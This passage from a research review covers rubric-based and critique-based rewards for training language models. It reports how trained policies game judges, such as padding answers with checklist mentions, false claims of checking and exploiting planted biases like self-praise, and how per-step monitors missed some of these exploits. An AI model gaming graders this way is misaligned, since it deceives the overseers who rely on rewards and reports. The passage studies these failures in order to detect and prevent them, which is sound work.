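where $p_i$ is the chance of meeting criterion $i$, the product covers the rest of its group, and the criteria are independent. If the policy recommends rest 90% of the time and an ambulance 10% of the time, the sum pays at a rate of 0.2 for rest and 0.4 for the ambulance. The grouped reward pays 0.06 and 0.54.

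The researchers checked the incentives before training by editing the untrained model's answers. Under the sum, mentioning a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about 1 point.

Regrouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, or about a third. A single overall score did at least as well, so one number from a judge that had read the whole checklist was safer than a sum of separate verdicts. But none of these rewards brought appropriateness close to the untrained model's. Adding up points across groups, which the paper blames for the remaining loss, can't explain all of it, because a version with only one group still scored 36.9. Omitted criteria and the judge's mistakes probably account for much of the rest. After the model was trained on the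 sum, on nearly half of the physicians' criteria a judge from the training judge's family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, up from about a quarter before training.

The result also varies by subject. Training on a sum lowered appropriateness less in science and dialogue than in medicine, and raised it in writing. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points. A model assigned the appropriateness scores, but it agreed with physicians almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 versus 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

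### What better labels can fix

Once somebody has noticed an omission, a developer can fix it by adding a label, such as "buries the main advice" if answers are becoming bloated. The failure clauses in the clinical study similarly named conditions that void a group. Before training, recommending a needless test raised the summed reward by 0.3 points but lowered the reward with failure clauses by 5.8 points.

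Labels can also help with aggregation if a single label covers several criteria. ALT's top dialogue label, "Harmless and very helpful", requires both qualities, so a harmful answer can't receive it, however helpful it is. Converting the labels to points and adding them up would remove that requirement.

Changing the labels won't stop a policy from exploiting the judge's mistakes. A judge that labels an opening brace "correct" may well label it "excellent" too. Preventing this requires a better judge, or information that the policy can't influence, such as a known correct answer or a test result.

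### Learning from wrong or flattering critiques

Conditional training teaches a policy to produce whatever tends to accompany praise. Suppose 40% of a policy's answers are right, 50% are wrong, and 10% are wrong but include a claim that they were checked. A critic praises these three groups 80%, 10% and 90% of the time, respectively. Conditioning on praise once raises the share of right answers to 70%, but it also doubles the share of wrong answers with the claim to 20%. In an idealised case where each round exactly reproduces the mix of answers praised in the previous one, accuracy peaks at 75% after two rounds, then falls to 55% after ten and 28% after twenty as wrong answers with the claim become more common. Accuracy rises and then falls as it does in over-optimisation, even though no step maximises a reward.

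Methods in which the policy revises its answer after reading a critique have a different weakness, which is that the policy may accept a mistaken critique. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that language models are more likely to accept a challenge to their answer when it includes reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong. The models were also more likely to accept casual remarks than feedback phrased as an evaluation. A detailed but mistaken critique may therefore do more harm than a mistaken label of "wrong". Accurate critiques can cause problems too, since *LANPO* (2025) reports that simply adding critiques of failed attempts to reinforcement learning leaked the answers and led to overfitting.

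A grader that rewards a model's existing mistakes is hard to detect from the reward. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model trained on answer keys consisting entirely of its own earlier mistakes. It earned 149% more reward than a model trained on correct keys because it already tended to give those answers. It also explored fewer alternatives. *Checking the Checkers* reports that wrong keys of this kind lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when a tenth of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. These experiments used right-or-wrong verdicts, but a critic with the same misconceptions as the model could reward its mistakes in the same way. Tayal and colleagues note that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the model's blind spots.

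One precaution is to look for agreement. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a paper on self-distillation, describes GATES, a method that samples several lines of reasoning from the tutor and trains on their consensus instead of assuming the tutor is right. But this does not help when the samples share errors, as the four judges did in the mathematics experiment.

### Are written verdicts easier to check?

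The best argument for verbal judgments may be that people can read them and notice when something is wrong. Readable criteria let Mahmoud and colleagues trace false credit to particular criteria and identify the judge's typical mistakes, which a single score would not have allowed. However, they found the false credit by using three stronger judges. Someone who read only GPT-4o-mini's verdicts would have seen a policy meeting more and more criteria.

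A judge's stated reasons may also be unreliable. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that judges comparing two answers often choose the right one but give a flawed critique. One remedy is to train the judge on its reasons too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict, so a judge needs both sound reasons and a correct verdict to score well. *Judging the Justification* (2026) instead trains judges to prefer the better-supported of two explanations for the same correct verdict.

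To test whether reward hacking can be detected, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a rubric judge a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words, and trained Qwen3-4B against that judge. The model exploited the bias in six of eight settings. Language-model monitors that examined outputs one step at a time missed three of the six cases, all three in healthcare, and giving them the scores did not help. Agents that could compare outputs from early and late in training detected all six.

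The policy also tended to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured trait was already associated with good answers. In healthcare, it began exploiting a bonus for phrases of blessing at about step 68. In instruction-following tasks, where self-praise was less common in good answers, it began exploiting a bonus for self-praise only at about step 478. The exploits that appear earliest may therefore be among the hardest to recognise in a single answer.

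Some exploits, such as a lone brace or a solution full of empty assurances, are obvious to anyone who reads the answers, whether the judge gives a verbal label or a number. Other exploits are not obvious. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the answers that fooled judges of school mathematics were ordinary wrong solutions.

Exploits may be easier to read when training changes a prompt instead of a model's weights. An instruction to exploit the judge has to be in the prompt to have any effect, while a model's weights can change without the model ever describing the exploit. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) looks for descriptions of the exploit in prompts written by GEPA and in the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that reinforcement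 learning can make a model exploit a misleading cue more often without making it mention the cue more often.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require reading verdicts. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This drop shrank as training improved the policy, and stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked. The correlation between the two measures was at least 0.91 in every run. GPT-4o-mini's scores, by contrast, were still at or near their highest at the end of training.
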